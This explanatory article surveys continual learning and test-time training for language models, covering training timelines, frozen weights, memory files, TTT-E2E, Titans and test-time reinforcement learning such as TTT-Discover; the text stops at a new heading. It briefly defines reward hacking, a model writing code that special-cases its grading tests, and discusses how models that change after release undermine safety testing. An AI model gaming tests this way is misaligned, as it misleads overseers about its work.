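# Continual and test-time learning: can AI models improve without waiting for the next training run?

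## What are the fast and slow loops of AI improvement, and what would it mean to merge them?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep learning after its developers release it. Researchers set out this goal in the 1990s, when they were working with small neural networks that learned one task after another. It now matters in practice for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they do very little of it. A company trains a model for weeks or months, tests it and releases it. Every conversation then uses the same fixed parameters until the company releases a replacement.

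Test-time training is a narrower idea. It means continuing to train a model for a few steps at "test time", when someone is using it, on the document or problem they have just supplied.

AI products currently improve through two loops. In the fast loop, which takes minutes to days, people (and increasingly AI agents) rewrite the instructions, notes and software around an unchanged model. In the slow loop, which takes weeks to months, developers change the model itself through new training. Merging the two would mean that the model itself learns from use within a day, or even before it writes its next paragraph. The large labs are interested. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was looking into models that go on learning "out in the wild" after training.

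### How developers make a model, and how long it takes

A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, its weights, each of which sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and measures how wrong the prediction was. That measure is the loss. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge every weight so that the loss shrinks a little, and the program nudges them all at once. This is one gradient step:

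*new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss*

The learning rate, which controls the size of the nudge, is usually tiny. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented every stage of training for six open models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, was pretrained for 450,000 gradient steps of about 34 million tokens each. Its learning rate peaked at 0.00014.

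Training can go wrong, so the team saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, about every 250 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The engineers restarted from a recent checkpoint several times, but the run kept failing at nearly the same place until they went back to step 196,000. During pretraining, they had to go back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, and no user ever encountered the broken versions.

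Pretraining produces a base model. It has most of the knowledge and general language ability of the finished product but, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. Post-training adapts it to those uses, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning takes more gradient steps on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts a task, its attempt is scored, and the update makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

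The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five copies of its model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each copy worked in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a program scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies' weights into one model in a few minutes and fine-tuned it to fill the remaining gaps.

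In reinforcement learning, on-policy data is training data produced by the current version of the model, rather than by an older version or a different model. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by writing code that special-cases the tests used to grade it.

A developer can also leave the main weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a note with your own modifications stuck into a cookbook, and says one takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video. It also suggests that no number of notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

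The clearest accounts of how long the whole process takes come from developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to a tested model with 32 billion weights, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Pretraining took around 47 of those days and post-training about nine, during which the developers ran each stage several times with different settings. The 56 days don't include the research needed to work out the training recipe. Post-training for the largest *K2-Horizon* model took 13.3 days, 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for fine-tuning, not counting the gaps for preparing data and waiting for machines.

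For the big commercial models the evidence is patchier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* treats a larger pretraining run at OpenAI as taking several months, and argues that commercial pressure led the company to build GPT-5 by doing heavy post-training on a smaller model instead. Releases can still be close together, and Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, counted six weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A model may take longer than that to make, because a developer can overlap the work on successive versions or do more post-training on an existing base.

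Testing adds more weeks. Some Nvidia employees tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks before their colleagues got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Safety work can also cause delays. In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release while it strengthened its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. A rough timeline for 2026 is therefore one and a half to several months of pretraining, at least a week or two of post-training, and a few weeks of testing.

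### Why developers freeze the weights

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out the importance of freezing the model. Once the weights stop changing, testers examine the same model that users get, so the test results stay valid until the next version.

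There is also a technical reason. Further training on new material tends to damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason today's language models are largely static. Scores can fall even in well-run training. The K2 Team gave its largest model four further rounds of pretraining on more carefully chosen data, and its score on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, was 85.8% after the first round, then 92.0%, 87.6% and 93.8%. A dip like that is harmless in a lab, because the developer chooses which checkpoint to release. If a model kept learning after release, people would be using it during the dips too.

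None of this forces developers to start from scratch each time. The K2 Team changed its mix of training data partway through pretraining and continued from the existing weights, and post-training is itself a continuation of pretraining. Transformer's claim that updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material is therefore too strong. Developers routinely update finished weights, but they mostly don't update them from what users type while the model is in public use.

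### What already improves within days

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it is given, and anyone can change the text. Better instructions in the prompt can immediately change what a model does without changing its weights. Most of the fast loop relies on this.

A memory file holds notes that an assistant's software keeps from earlier work, such as a user's preferences or the quirks of a codebase, and gives to the model at the start of the next session. A skill file holds written instructions for a particular kind of task, and an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools) loads it when that task comes up. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that calls the model, selects its input and runs its tools. Programmers and AI agents can both rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) analyses a system in which the harness,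 the skills, an archive and a memory of feedback can all change after every round of tasks, though its mathematical analysis holds the model itself fixed.

When Anthropic's Claude appears to remember someone, the software has looked up notes from past chats that it stored in a separate database. People often mistake this for the model learning. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. The comparison somewhat understates the value of notes, which can also carry a great deal of human expertise, but it is right about the mechanism. Whatever the system has picked up has to pass through the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, every time it is needed.

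The fast loop also has limitations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose training ended in January. It has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. A good memory file would help with both problems, but people disagree about whether it would help enough.

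### What counts as continual learning

The term "continual learning" has broadened over time. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives two definitions. In the classical one, a neural network adapts its weights to a sequence of tasks or to changing data, possibly using stored examples. The wider definition, for agents built on language models, covers any use of experience and feedback to update the weights, the persistent state of the harness, or both. By that definition, an assistant that keeps a memory file is already a continual learner. "Weight-based continual learning" is a clearer term when the weights themselves change.

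Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the mechanisms into three levels:

- CL1, in-context learning. Information builds up over the turns of one session and affects later answers, then disappears when the session ends. Any ordinary multi-turn chat does this.
- CL2, storage-based learning. The system writes to an external store and consults it in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. Chatbot memory and skill files belong here.
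- CL3, parameter-based learning. Experience after release changes the system's own parameters, which for a language model chiefly means its weights.

The levels rest on a simple formalism. It describes a system by an internal state *z*, which can include past inputs, stored memories and weights, and treats each answer to an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on *z* and *x*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. This definition is stricter than the everyday one, which requires only that the weights stay fixed. A chatbot with a memory feature can have fixed weights and still not be frozen in this sense, because its stored memories change.

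Test-time training is hard to place in this scheme. The project page by Pacchiardi and colleagues lists it as an example of CL3, but their definition of CL3 requires changes that persist across sessions, and many test-time methods discard their changes as soon as the document or problem is finished. The difficulty arises because the scheme uses a single scale for both what changes and how long the change lasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude one-off fine-tuning requested by a user and new versions released by a company, because neither is continuous or autonomous. A company that retrains its model every few hours is a borderline case.

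### Four questions for sorting the proposals

It works better to ask separately what an update changes, whether it lasts, whether other copies of the model share it, and who approves it. Four cases show how much the answers can differ.

| Case | What changes | Does it last? | Who shares it? | Who approves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory file | Text outside the model | Yes, until someone edits or deletes it | Usually one user or one team | The user, if anyone; an agent may write it unprompted |
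| A model that adapts to one document | Weights, often only a small part of them | No | Nobody | The developer approves the method in advance, and nobody checks the individual update |
| A model retrained on user feedback every few hours | Weights | Yes | Everyone who uses the service | The developer, mostly through quick automated tests |
| A yearly pretraining run | All the weights | Yes, until the next model | Everyone who uses the service | The developer, after weeks of testing |

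In an example of the third case, the makers of the coding tool Cursor have used its users' sessions to update a model as often as every five hours.

The risk of an update depends partly on how long it lasts. The system discards a temporary update when the session or problem ends, so the update can do damage only while it is in place, and the next user starts from the tested weights. A persistent update carries over, so its errors can accumulate, and each new update changes a model that already differs from the tested one. Drift is the distance between the model in service and the version that testers evaluated.

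Persistent changes to weights are also harder to undo than changes to notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Training teams routinely go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this crude remedy discards everything the model has learned since then, including whatever was useful. It also requires someone to notice the problem and know roughly when it began.

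Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a developer can run storage-based and weight-based learning separately for each user, or centrally on a single model. Central updates can spread one customer's correction to every user, but they can spread a bad lesson the same way. Separate updates limit a bad lesson to one user, but a service with a million users might then be running a million slightly different models, too many for any testing team to examine.

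Much of the slow loop's safety comes from the time it gives people to examine a model before it ships. An update every five hours leaves time for little beyond automated checks, and an update on every document leaves no time for checks, so any approval has to cover the update procedure and its limits rather than each new model.

Merging the loops would matter a great deal if it removed the wait for training runs, but that is far from certain. Small updates from daily use may not replace months of pretraining, in which case the slow loop would still be needed. The wait is one of the limits on how quickly AI systems that do AI research could improve their successors. It is also unclear whether models would keep their old abilities and their capacity to learn new ones through thousands of updates, and whether oversight would still work, since nearly all current testing assumes that a model doesn't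 change after it is approved.

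## How can a model change its weights while it reads?

A model can change its weights while it reads by training on the text it is reading. The software splits the document into chunks. The model predicts each next token in a chunk, as it did in pretraining, and the system computes the loss by comparing those predictions with the actual text. The system then takes one gradient step on some of the weights before the model reads the next chunk. Suppose a novel has a character called Maren Oakes, who appears nowhere in the model's training data. After a step on the chunk that introduces her, the model is slightly more likely to predict "Oakes" after "Maren", even when that chunk is no longer in its input.

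The idea is fairly old. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, and later Ben Krause and colleagues (2018), updated language models on the text they had just processed, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2020 to help models handle inputs unlike their training data. Their method briefly trains the model on a side task made from the unlabelled input. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of the idea on long text, using a method called TTT-E2E.

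### Why put a document into the weights?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each token separately and holds much of the knowledge from training. The attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token, and compares every new token with all the stored keys.

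Full attention, which covers the whole text, recalls details almost perfectly, but the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a blog post about TTT-E2E, processing the ten-millionth token takes a million times longer than processing the tenth.

Some designs need less computation. Sliding-window attention looks back only over the last few thousand tokens, and recurrent networks such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet compress everything so far into a summary of fixed size. Both use a constant amount of computation per token, but they make poorer use of long texts. Test-time training also keeps computation per token constant, and its summary is a set of weights, which can be large. In a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, 88 million change during reading.

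### The inner update and the outer objective

The update during reading has the same form as a gradient step in pretraining:

*W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(t)*

*W(t)* stands for the adjustable weights while the model reads chunk *t*, *L(t)* is its average next-token loss on that chunk, and *η* is the learning rate. The model predicts each chunk before training on it, so a low loss can't come from having already seen the answers.

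The starting weights, *W(0)*, have to come from somewhere. The obvious choice is a model that has finished normal pretraining, which is what dynamic evaluation mostly used. But normal pretraining looks for weights that do well if they never change. Over a document of *n* chunks, it minimises

*[L₀(W(0)) + L₁(W(0)) + … + Lₙ₋₁(W(0))] / n*

whereas TTT-E2E minimises the loss the model will actually have as it adapts:

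*[L₀(W(0)) + L₁(W(1)) + … + Lₙ₋₁(W(n−1))] / n*

In both cases the developer averages over many training documents and adjusts only *W(0)*, and the update rule then produces the later weights from it. Researchers call the updates during reading the inner loop and the search for good starting weights the outer loop. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. The inner loop runs whenever someone uses the model. The outer loop belongs to the slow loop because it runs only during the developer's training.

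The outer loop takes a lot of computation because it has to calculate how a small change to *W(0)* would alter every later update. Each update already contains a gradient, so the software has to compute gradients of gradients.

### Two inner steps with a single weight

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows why an ordinary starting point can adapt badly. It predicts *w* times *x* for an input *x*, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Two kinds of document are equally common. In type A, *x* is always 2 and the right answer is 2, so the ideal weight is 1. In type B, *x* is always 1 and the right answer is −1, so the ideal weight is −1. Normal training settles on *w* = 0.6, where the average loss is 1.6, the lowest possible for any fixed weight.

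On a type A document, the model starts by predicting 1.2, which is 0.8 too low. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (−0.8) = −3.2, so the first step raises *w* by 0.32, to 0.92. The second step raises it to 0.984, close to the ideal value of 1. On a type B document, the model predicts 0.6 when the answer is −1. The gradient is 2 × 1 × 1.6 = 3.2, so the first step lowers *w* by 0.32, to 0.28, and the second lowers it to 0.024, still about 1 above the ideal value of −1.

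The first steps for the two documents are the same size because normal training stops where the pulls from the two kinds of document cancel out. But the weight had to move only 0.4 to reach the type A answer, and 1.6 to reach the type B answer. Normal training put the weight close to the type A answer, which was easy to reach anyway.

The outer loop accounts for this when it sets the starting weight. If the starting weight moves by 0.1, the weight after two steps moves by 0.004 on a type A document and by 0.064 on a type B document. The starting weight therefore has little effect on type A documents, so it makes sense to place it near the type B answer. If only the loss on the third chunk counted, the best starting weight would be about −0.97.

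| Starting weight | Document | After step 1 | After step 2 | Loss on third chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (normal training) | A | 0.92 | 0.984 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 (normal training) | B | 0.28 | 0.024 | 1.05 |
| −0.97 (trained to adapt) | A | 0.606 | 0.921 | 0.025 |
| −0.97 (trained to adapt) | B | −0.976 | −0.981 | 0.0004 |

With a starting weight of −0.97, the average loss on the third chunk falls from 0.52 to 0.013, but the average loss before any adaptation is 7.8. The real TTT-E2E objective counts every chunk, including the first, so the best starting weight is a compromise. Over three chunks it is 0.34, which lowers the average loss only from 0.99 to 0.92.

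Tandon and colleagues found a much bigger gap in a small experiment with real text. They removed the attention layers from a two-block transformer, so it had no memory of anything before the current token, and tested it on passages of 128 tokens. Test-time training that started from normally trained weights did only slightly better than no test-time training. When it started from weights trained to be updated this way, the model did almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

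### Making it work in a larger model

Updating after every token is slow, because the steps can't run in parallel, and unstable, because a single odd token can produce a huge gradient. TTT-E2E therefore updates the weights about once every 1,000 tokens. Until each update, the weights hold nothing from the current batch, so the model also uses a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens. The window acts as short-term memory and the changing weights as long-term memory.

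The method updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. When the researchers also updated the attention layers in the inner loop, the outer loop became unstable. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, they gave each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed, and shrank the MLPs throughout the network to keep the total number of weights the same.

When the model is generating text, it trains on its own output only after producing a full batch of tokens.

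### What the experiments found

The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights, each trained on 164 billion tokens. Pretraining used filtered web text in stretches of 8,000 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned separate versions on books, at context lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and measured next-token loss on books they had held back. They compared TTT-E2E with six other designs:

- a transformer with full attention;
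- a transformer with only sliding-window attention;
- a hybrid with one full-attention layer for every five sliding-window layers;
- Mamba 2;
- Gated DeltaNet;
- TTT-KVB, an earlier kind of test-time training in which each layer learns to match keys to values.

As the context grew, TTT-E2E kept the same small lead over full attention, while the other designs fell further behind. At 128,000 tokens, sliding-window attention alone performed worst, and adding test-time training to it gave the best result. Part of the gap comes from how the models were trained. Long documents leave fewer examples in each training batch, which makes the gradients noisier. Beyond 32,000 tokens, this noise hurt several of the other designs more than the extra context helped them.

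TTT-E2E has a modest lead over full attention. With models of 760 million weights and 8,000 tokens of context, its loss was 2.805, against 2.827 for full attention, which makes the correct next token about 2% more probable on average. Most of the lead comes from early in the text. It is present in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has taken a gradient step, and is small by the end. The researchers' explanation is that fixed weights have to work for everything that might follow, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to work for the current batch. So the experiment shows that the method keeps pace with full attention on long texts with much less computation, but not that it makes better use of them.

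In the 24-layer model, the method fell behind full attention as texts got longer when it updated only the last one or three layers. It kept up when it updated the last six, and updating the last twelve worked about as well.

TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times faster than full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia reports a 35-times speedup at 2 million tokens, but the accuracy tests stopped at 128,000.

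TTT-E2E's extra computing time comes during training. At 8,000 tokens of context, where developers do most of their pretraining, it trained 3.4 times more slowly than full attention, though at 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times faster. Much of the slowdown occurs because the fastest standard code for attention doesn't support gradients of gradients. The researchers suggest writing new code, or starting from a normally pretrained transformer and using the outer loop only for the last part of training, but they had tried neither.

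TTT-E2E clearly failed one test, called needle-in-a-haystack, in which the model has to find a short, irrelevant string, such as a passkey, hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, full attention found the passkey 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. Sliding-window attention alone managed 7%, so updating the weights didn't help. Gradient steps store information that helps predict the rest of the text, and a random passkey doesn't. NVIDIA compares the weights to a brain and document retrieval systems to a notepad, and argues that an AI agent's productivity depends mostly on the brain. That may be true, but these experiments measured next-token loss and didn't test agents. A coding assistant would struggle if it forgot the exact name of a function it had read an hour earlier.

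There is less evidence about what happens when the model trains on its own writing. In one test, each model continued a book for 8,000 tokens, and another model, Qwen3-8B, scored the results. TTT-E2E's text scored better than full attention's, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. These were base models, so the test doesn't show how a finished assistant would behave after hours of learning from its own output.

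### Titans: a separate memory that learns

Google researchers had already taken a different approach. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, left the main network's weights fixed during use and added a small neural network to serve as its memory. Only the memory's weights change as the model reads. It learns to produce each token's value from its key, and the size of its error measures how surprising the token is:

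*S(t) = η(t)·S(t−1) − θ(t)·∇ℓ(t)*

*M(t) = (1 − α(t))·M(t−1) + S(t)*

*M* stands for the memory's weights and *ℓ* for its error in matching keys to values. The running total *S* carries some of the surprise forward, so the memory also records what comes just after a surprising moment. The coefficient *α* controls how much the memory forgets, from almost nothing near 0 to everything at 1. The network sets *η*, *θ* and *α* according to the text it is reading.

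The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. In one needle-in-a-haystack test at 16,000 tokens, the best version found the needle 95.2% of the time, while Mamba 2, DeltaNet and an earlier test-time training design never found it. Forgetting was the most useful part of the memory, and removing it lowered the score on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the needle tests by Tandon and colleagues. In those tests, TTT-KVB, which they describe as similar in design to Titans, found the passkey only 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens. The models differed in size, training data, text length and how attention used the memory, so the two sets of tests don't show whether this sort of memory can hold exact details. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the memory made up for information lost when the software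 cuts a text into chunks, but that updating the memory while the rest of the network stayed frozen did not produce meaningful learning at test time.

Researchers also disagree about whether networks of this type are learning at all. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, gave extra inner steps to existing designs that match keys to values. The memory fitted its keys and values better, but the model performed worse. They then retrained a language model with the inner gradient reversed, so that every update made the memory's fit worse. Its perplexity was 16.19, against 16.43 for the normal version (lower perplexity means better prediction).

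Their explanation is mathematical. If you write out all the inner updates, the layer's output takes the form

*output = q·(S₀ + k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + …)*

where *q* comes from the current token and each *k* and *v* from an earlier one. This is linear attention, a known and cheaper type of attention that keeps a running sum instead of a list of keys and values. Reversing the gradient flips the sign of every *v*, and the layers around the memory simply learn to flip it back. The full test-time training model did beat a plain linear-attention version, but by less than one point of perplexity.

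The argument doesn't cover TTT-E2E, whose inner loop trains on the next-token loss of the whole network. It may not apply to every key-value design either. In *GradMem* (2026), a model stores a text in a small memory by gradient descent, then answers questions without access to the text. Extra inner steps reduced the inner loss and also produced more correct answers.

### Nested Learning: parts that update at different speeds

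*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general proposal than Titans. It describes a transformer as a system with two extreme speeds, since the information in attention changes with every token and the MLP weights never change after training. It proposes a "continuum memory system", which adds parts that update at different rates in between. For example, one part might change with every chunk, another after every 16 chunks and a third after every 256. The faster parts adapt more quickly but forget sooner than the slower ones. Information that a fast part has lost may survive in a slower one, which can partly restore it.

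The researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and describe its results as promising on tests that included learning a new language and answering questions about a new body of text. In principle, Hope goes further towards continual learning than TTT-E2E because some of its parts are meant to retain knowledge over long periods.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), finds this insufficient because Hope strengthens only the memories that the current text calls up. Hope also learns only from that text, so it misses connections between new knowledge and what the model had already learned. The paper proposes adding a separate offline phase, loosely modelled on how the brain consolidates memories during sleep.

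### Adding the ability to existing models

TTT-E2E, as tested, needs its own pretraining run, which is a lot of work for a developer that already has a good model. Several groups in 2026 tried to add test-time training to finished models instead. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, updates the last weight matrix in existing MLPs and works best in chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. Many earlier methods trained the memory to reproduce the current token. In the example of the novel, this would teach the model that "Maren" goes with "Maren", which is useless for prediction. The new update links each token to what comes after it, so "Maren" points to "Oakes". After some further training, a model with 4 billion weights did better than its competitors on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens.

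Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, refined the target of each update, using the model's own internal state at the next token. They tested four released models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests, rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points, and scores on questions about real long documents rose by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-7B. They also ran the ByteDance method with the same data and computing budget and found no consistent gain over the released models on RULER. So the choice of target seems to matter a lot, and no method yet works reliably across labs.

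Liu and Liu (2026), in *GradLev*, went back to updating after every token. To make training fast enough, they used a helper network that estimates the gradients for the whole text at once and is discarded after training. They tested a model with 300 million weights, updating only the final MLP during reading. Its loss was 2.5707, compared with 2.5733 for a model whose weights never changed. The gain is tiny, and they call their results preliminary.

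Changing the weights may not be the best way to learn from a text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights fixed during reading and has the model pause at intervals to reprocess the latest stretch of text, which improves the keys and values it has stored. With one extra pass per stretch, a model with 1.2 billion weights needed 2.1 times fewer tokens of unfamiliar code to reach the same loss as a model without pauses. With three extra passes, it needed 2.39 times fewer. Generating text took under 3% longer with one extra pass and about 8% longer with three, while training took roughly two and four times as much computing, respectively. The pausing models did slightly worse at the start of a text, before the first pause. Because the method keeps full attention, it doesn't have to give up exact recall.

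### What happens when the document ends

In nearly all of these experiments, the weight changes last no longer than the document, so what the model learns from one user's document doesn't carry over to other users, or to the same user the next day. TTT-E2E resets its changing weights for each new text, Ouyang and colleagues restore the original matrix after every example, and GradLev resets whenever a document or context window ends.

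A developer could skip the reset. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot controller that learned from a continuous video stream, in which leaving out the reset improved results much more. But each second of a robot's video closely resembles the last, while a chatbot's next conversation may be unrelated to the previous one. The outer loop also prepared *W(0)* to adapt over a single text of at most 128,000 tokens, so it is unclear what the weights would look like after a thousand unrelated documents. The fixed second MLP protects only part of what the model knew.

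The other limit is that the ability to adapt comes from earlier training. TTT-E2E's *W(0)* requires a full pretraining run, which is slower than usual, and the methods that start from released models need further training before their updates help. A model can learn a novel's characters or a codebase's habits as it reads, but a *W(0)* with broader knowledge and stronger skills still has to wait for the developer's next training run.

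The inner loop can also train on text the model wrote itself. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), a model makes several attempts at a problem, takes a few gradient steps on them with a LoRA adapter, and writes its final answer with the updated weights. As in TTT-E2E, an outer loop prepares the starting weights, but here it scores them on the final answer.

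## Can a model be trained on a single hard problem while solving it?

A model can be trained on a single hard problem while solving it if a program can score its attempts. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions to the problem, a checker scores them, and a gradient step makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model writes the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Developers use the same kind of training before release, but here the model trains on the problem someone wants solved. Because it learns from its own attempts, the result depends on how well the checker separates good attempts from bad ones.

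### How one run works

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used this approach on open problems in mathematics, programming and biology. Their method is called TTT-Discover, and their main model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights. One task was to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip. A run on that task goes like this:

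1. The software picks earlier solutions from an archive, aiming for eight per round. At the start the archive holds only a slow, unoptimised kernel.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting point, 512 in all, and reasons at length before it writes the code.
3. The checker runs every kernel. A kernel that gives wrong results or takes too long scores zero, and the others score in proportion to 1/runtime.
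4. The archive stores the attempts, and the system takes one gradient step on a LoRA adapter.
5. The updated model starts the next round. After 50 rounds and 25,600 attempts, the system returns the fastest kernel it found, whichever round it came from.

The software chooses which old solutions to build on with a formula adapted from game-playing programs:

*priority = Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)*

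*Q* is the best score the model has reached from that solution, and *P* is larger for solutions that rank high in the archive. *T* is the number of choices so far, *n* is the number of times the software has built on this solution or its descendants, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. A rarely used solution has a small *n*, so it can still be chosen even if its score is mediocre.

The researchers estimate that a run costs about $500 on Tinker, a commercial training service. They based the estimate on the amount of text the model reads and writes, so it probably leaves out the cost of running the kernels.

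### Why average performance is the wrong target

A chatbot's developer wants good answers on average because people will use the model repeatedly, but someone looking for a faster kernel needs only one good answer, even if the other 25,599 are useless. The average is also a poor guide near the record. If the best known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but the score rises by only about 5%.

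TTT-Discover therefore maximises what the researchers call an entropic objective. For attempts that start from the same solution, it amounts to

*(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × score))*

Suppose the model can write a safe program that always scores 5, or a risky one that scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The average scores are 5 and 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards safe programs. With *β* = 1, the entropic objective gives 5 for the safe program and about 7.7 for the risky one, so training pushes the model towards risky programs. With *β* = 0.1, the values are 5 and about 1.6, close to the ordinary averages.

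As *β* grows, the objective gets closer to counting only the best score. But a large *β* made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. The system therefore chooses a new *β* for each group of attempts. A penalty also stops the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched these parts on and off for TriMul, an operation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The table gives the runtime of the best kernel from each set-up, in microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip.

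| | Starts from scratch each time | Builds on archived solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training on the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training on the entropic objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The archive accounts for most of the improvement and needs no training. Training without the archive achieved almost nothing, and combining the archive with training on the average score added little. Combining it with training on the entropic objective cut the running time by 42% compared with the archive alone. Of the six set-ups, only that one beat the best human kernel, which took 1,371 microseconds. Each figure is for the best kernel from a run, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps.

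### How much training adds to search

TTT-Discover's lead over frozen models varied a lot across its other tasks. On a production-planning problem from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest, it scored 848.4 million, slightly above the human winner's 847.7 million. The same model with frozen weights scored 772.4 million when given 25,600 independent attempts.

The gap was much smaller on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. If the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* are split into two equal groups, some difference between a number in one group and a number in the other must occur often. The problem asks how rarely the most common difference can occur, and better examples lower the upper bound. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, against 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches with frozen models. But frozen gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve, with 0.380906.

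Those frozen runs had no archive, so they understate what search can do. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave frozen models the archive and compared them with the published TTT-Discover scores. On a related inequality, where lower is better, the small model Qwen3-8B tied, scoring 1.50524 frozen and 1.50525 with training. The larger gpt-oss-120b did better with training, scoring 1.50287 against 1.50597 frozen. The paper also found that a written memory did better than training on all five of its tasks.

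Single runs are weak evidence when the gaps are this small. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged three runs for each method and gave every method the same number of attempts. With a model of 8 billion weights, TTT-Discover beat the best frozen search on all six maths tasks, mostly by small margins, but clearly lost on cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity in single cells, scoring 0.647 against 0.712 on one dataset. To keep the model exploring, Feng and colleagues then added a reward for word choices that a small helper network failed to predict. That version beat every frozen method they tested, at both 8 billion and 14 billion weights.

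Probably the strongest later result of 2026 came from training a smaller part of the system. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains only a model with 8 billion weights, which proposes changes to an earlier solution in plain language. A much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the code. A run takes 30 updates on 128 attempts each, a fraction of TTT-Discover's budget. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, the system scored 91.89, against 89.10 for the best human solution and 83.80 for GLM-5.2 in an elaborate frozen search system. The trained and frozen systems had different budgets, so training doesn't account for the whole gap between them.

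The choice of frozen model also mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write the code instead, the score was 83.19. Training gpt-oss-120b directly gave 83.72, but training only the small model cost about 58% less. An afternoon of training can improve a model, but using a stronger model from the slow loop may help more.

### Learning from easier versions of the problem

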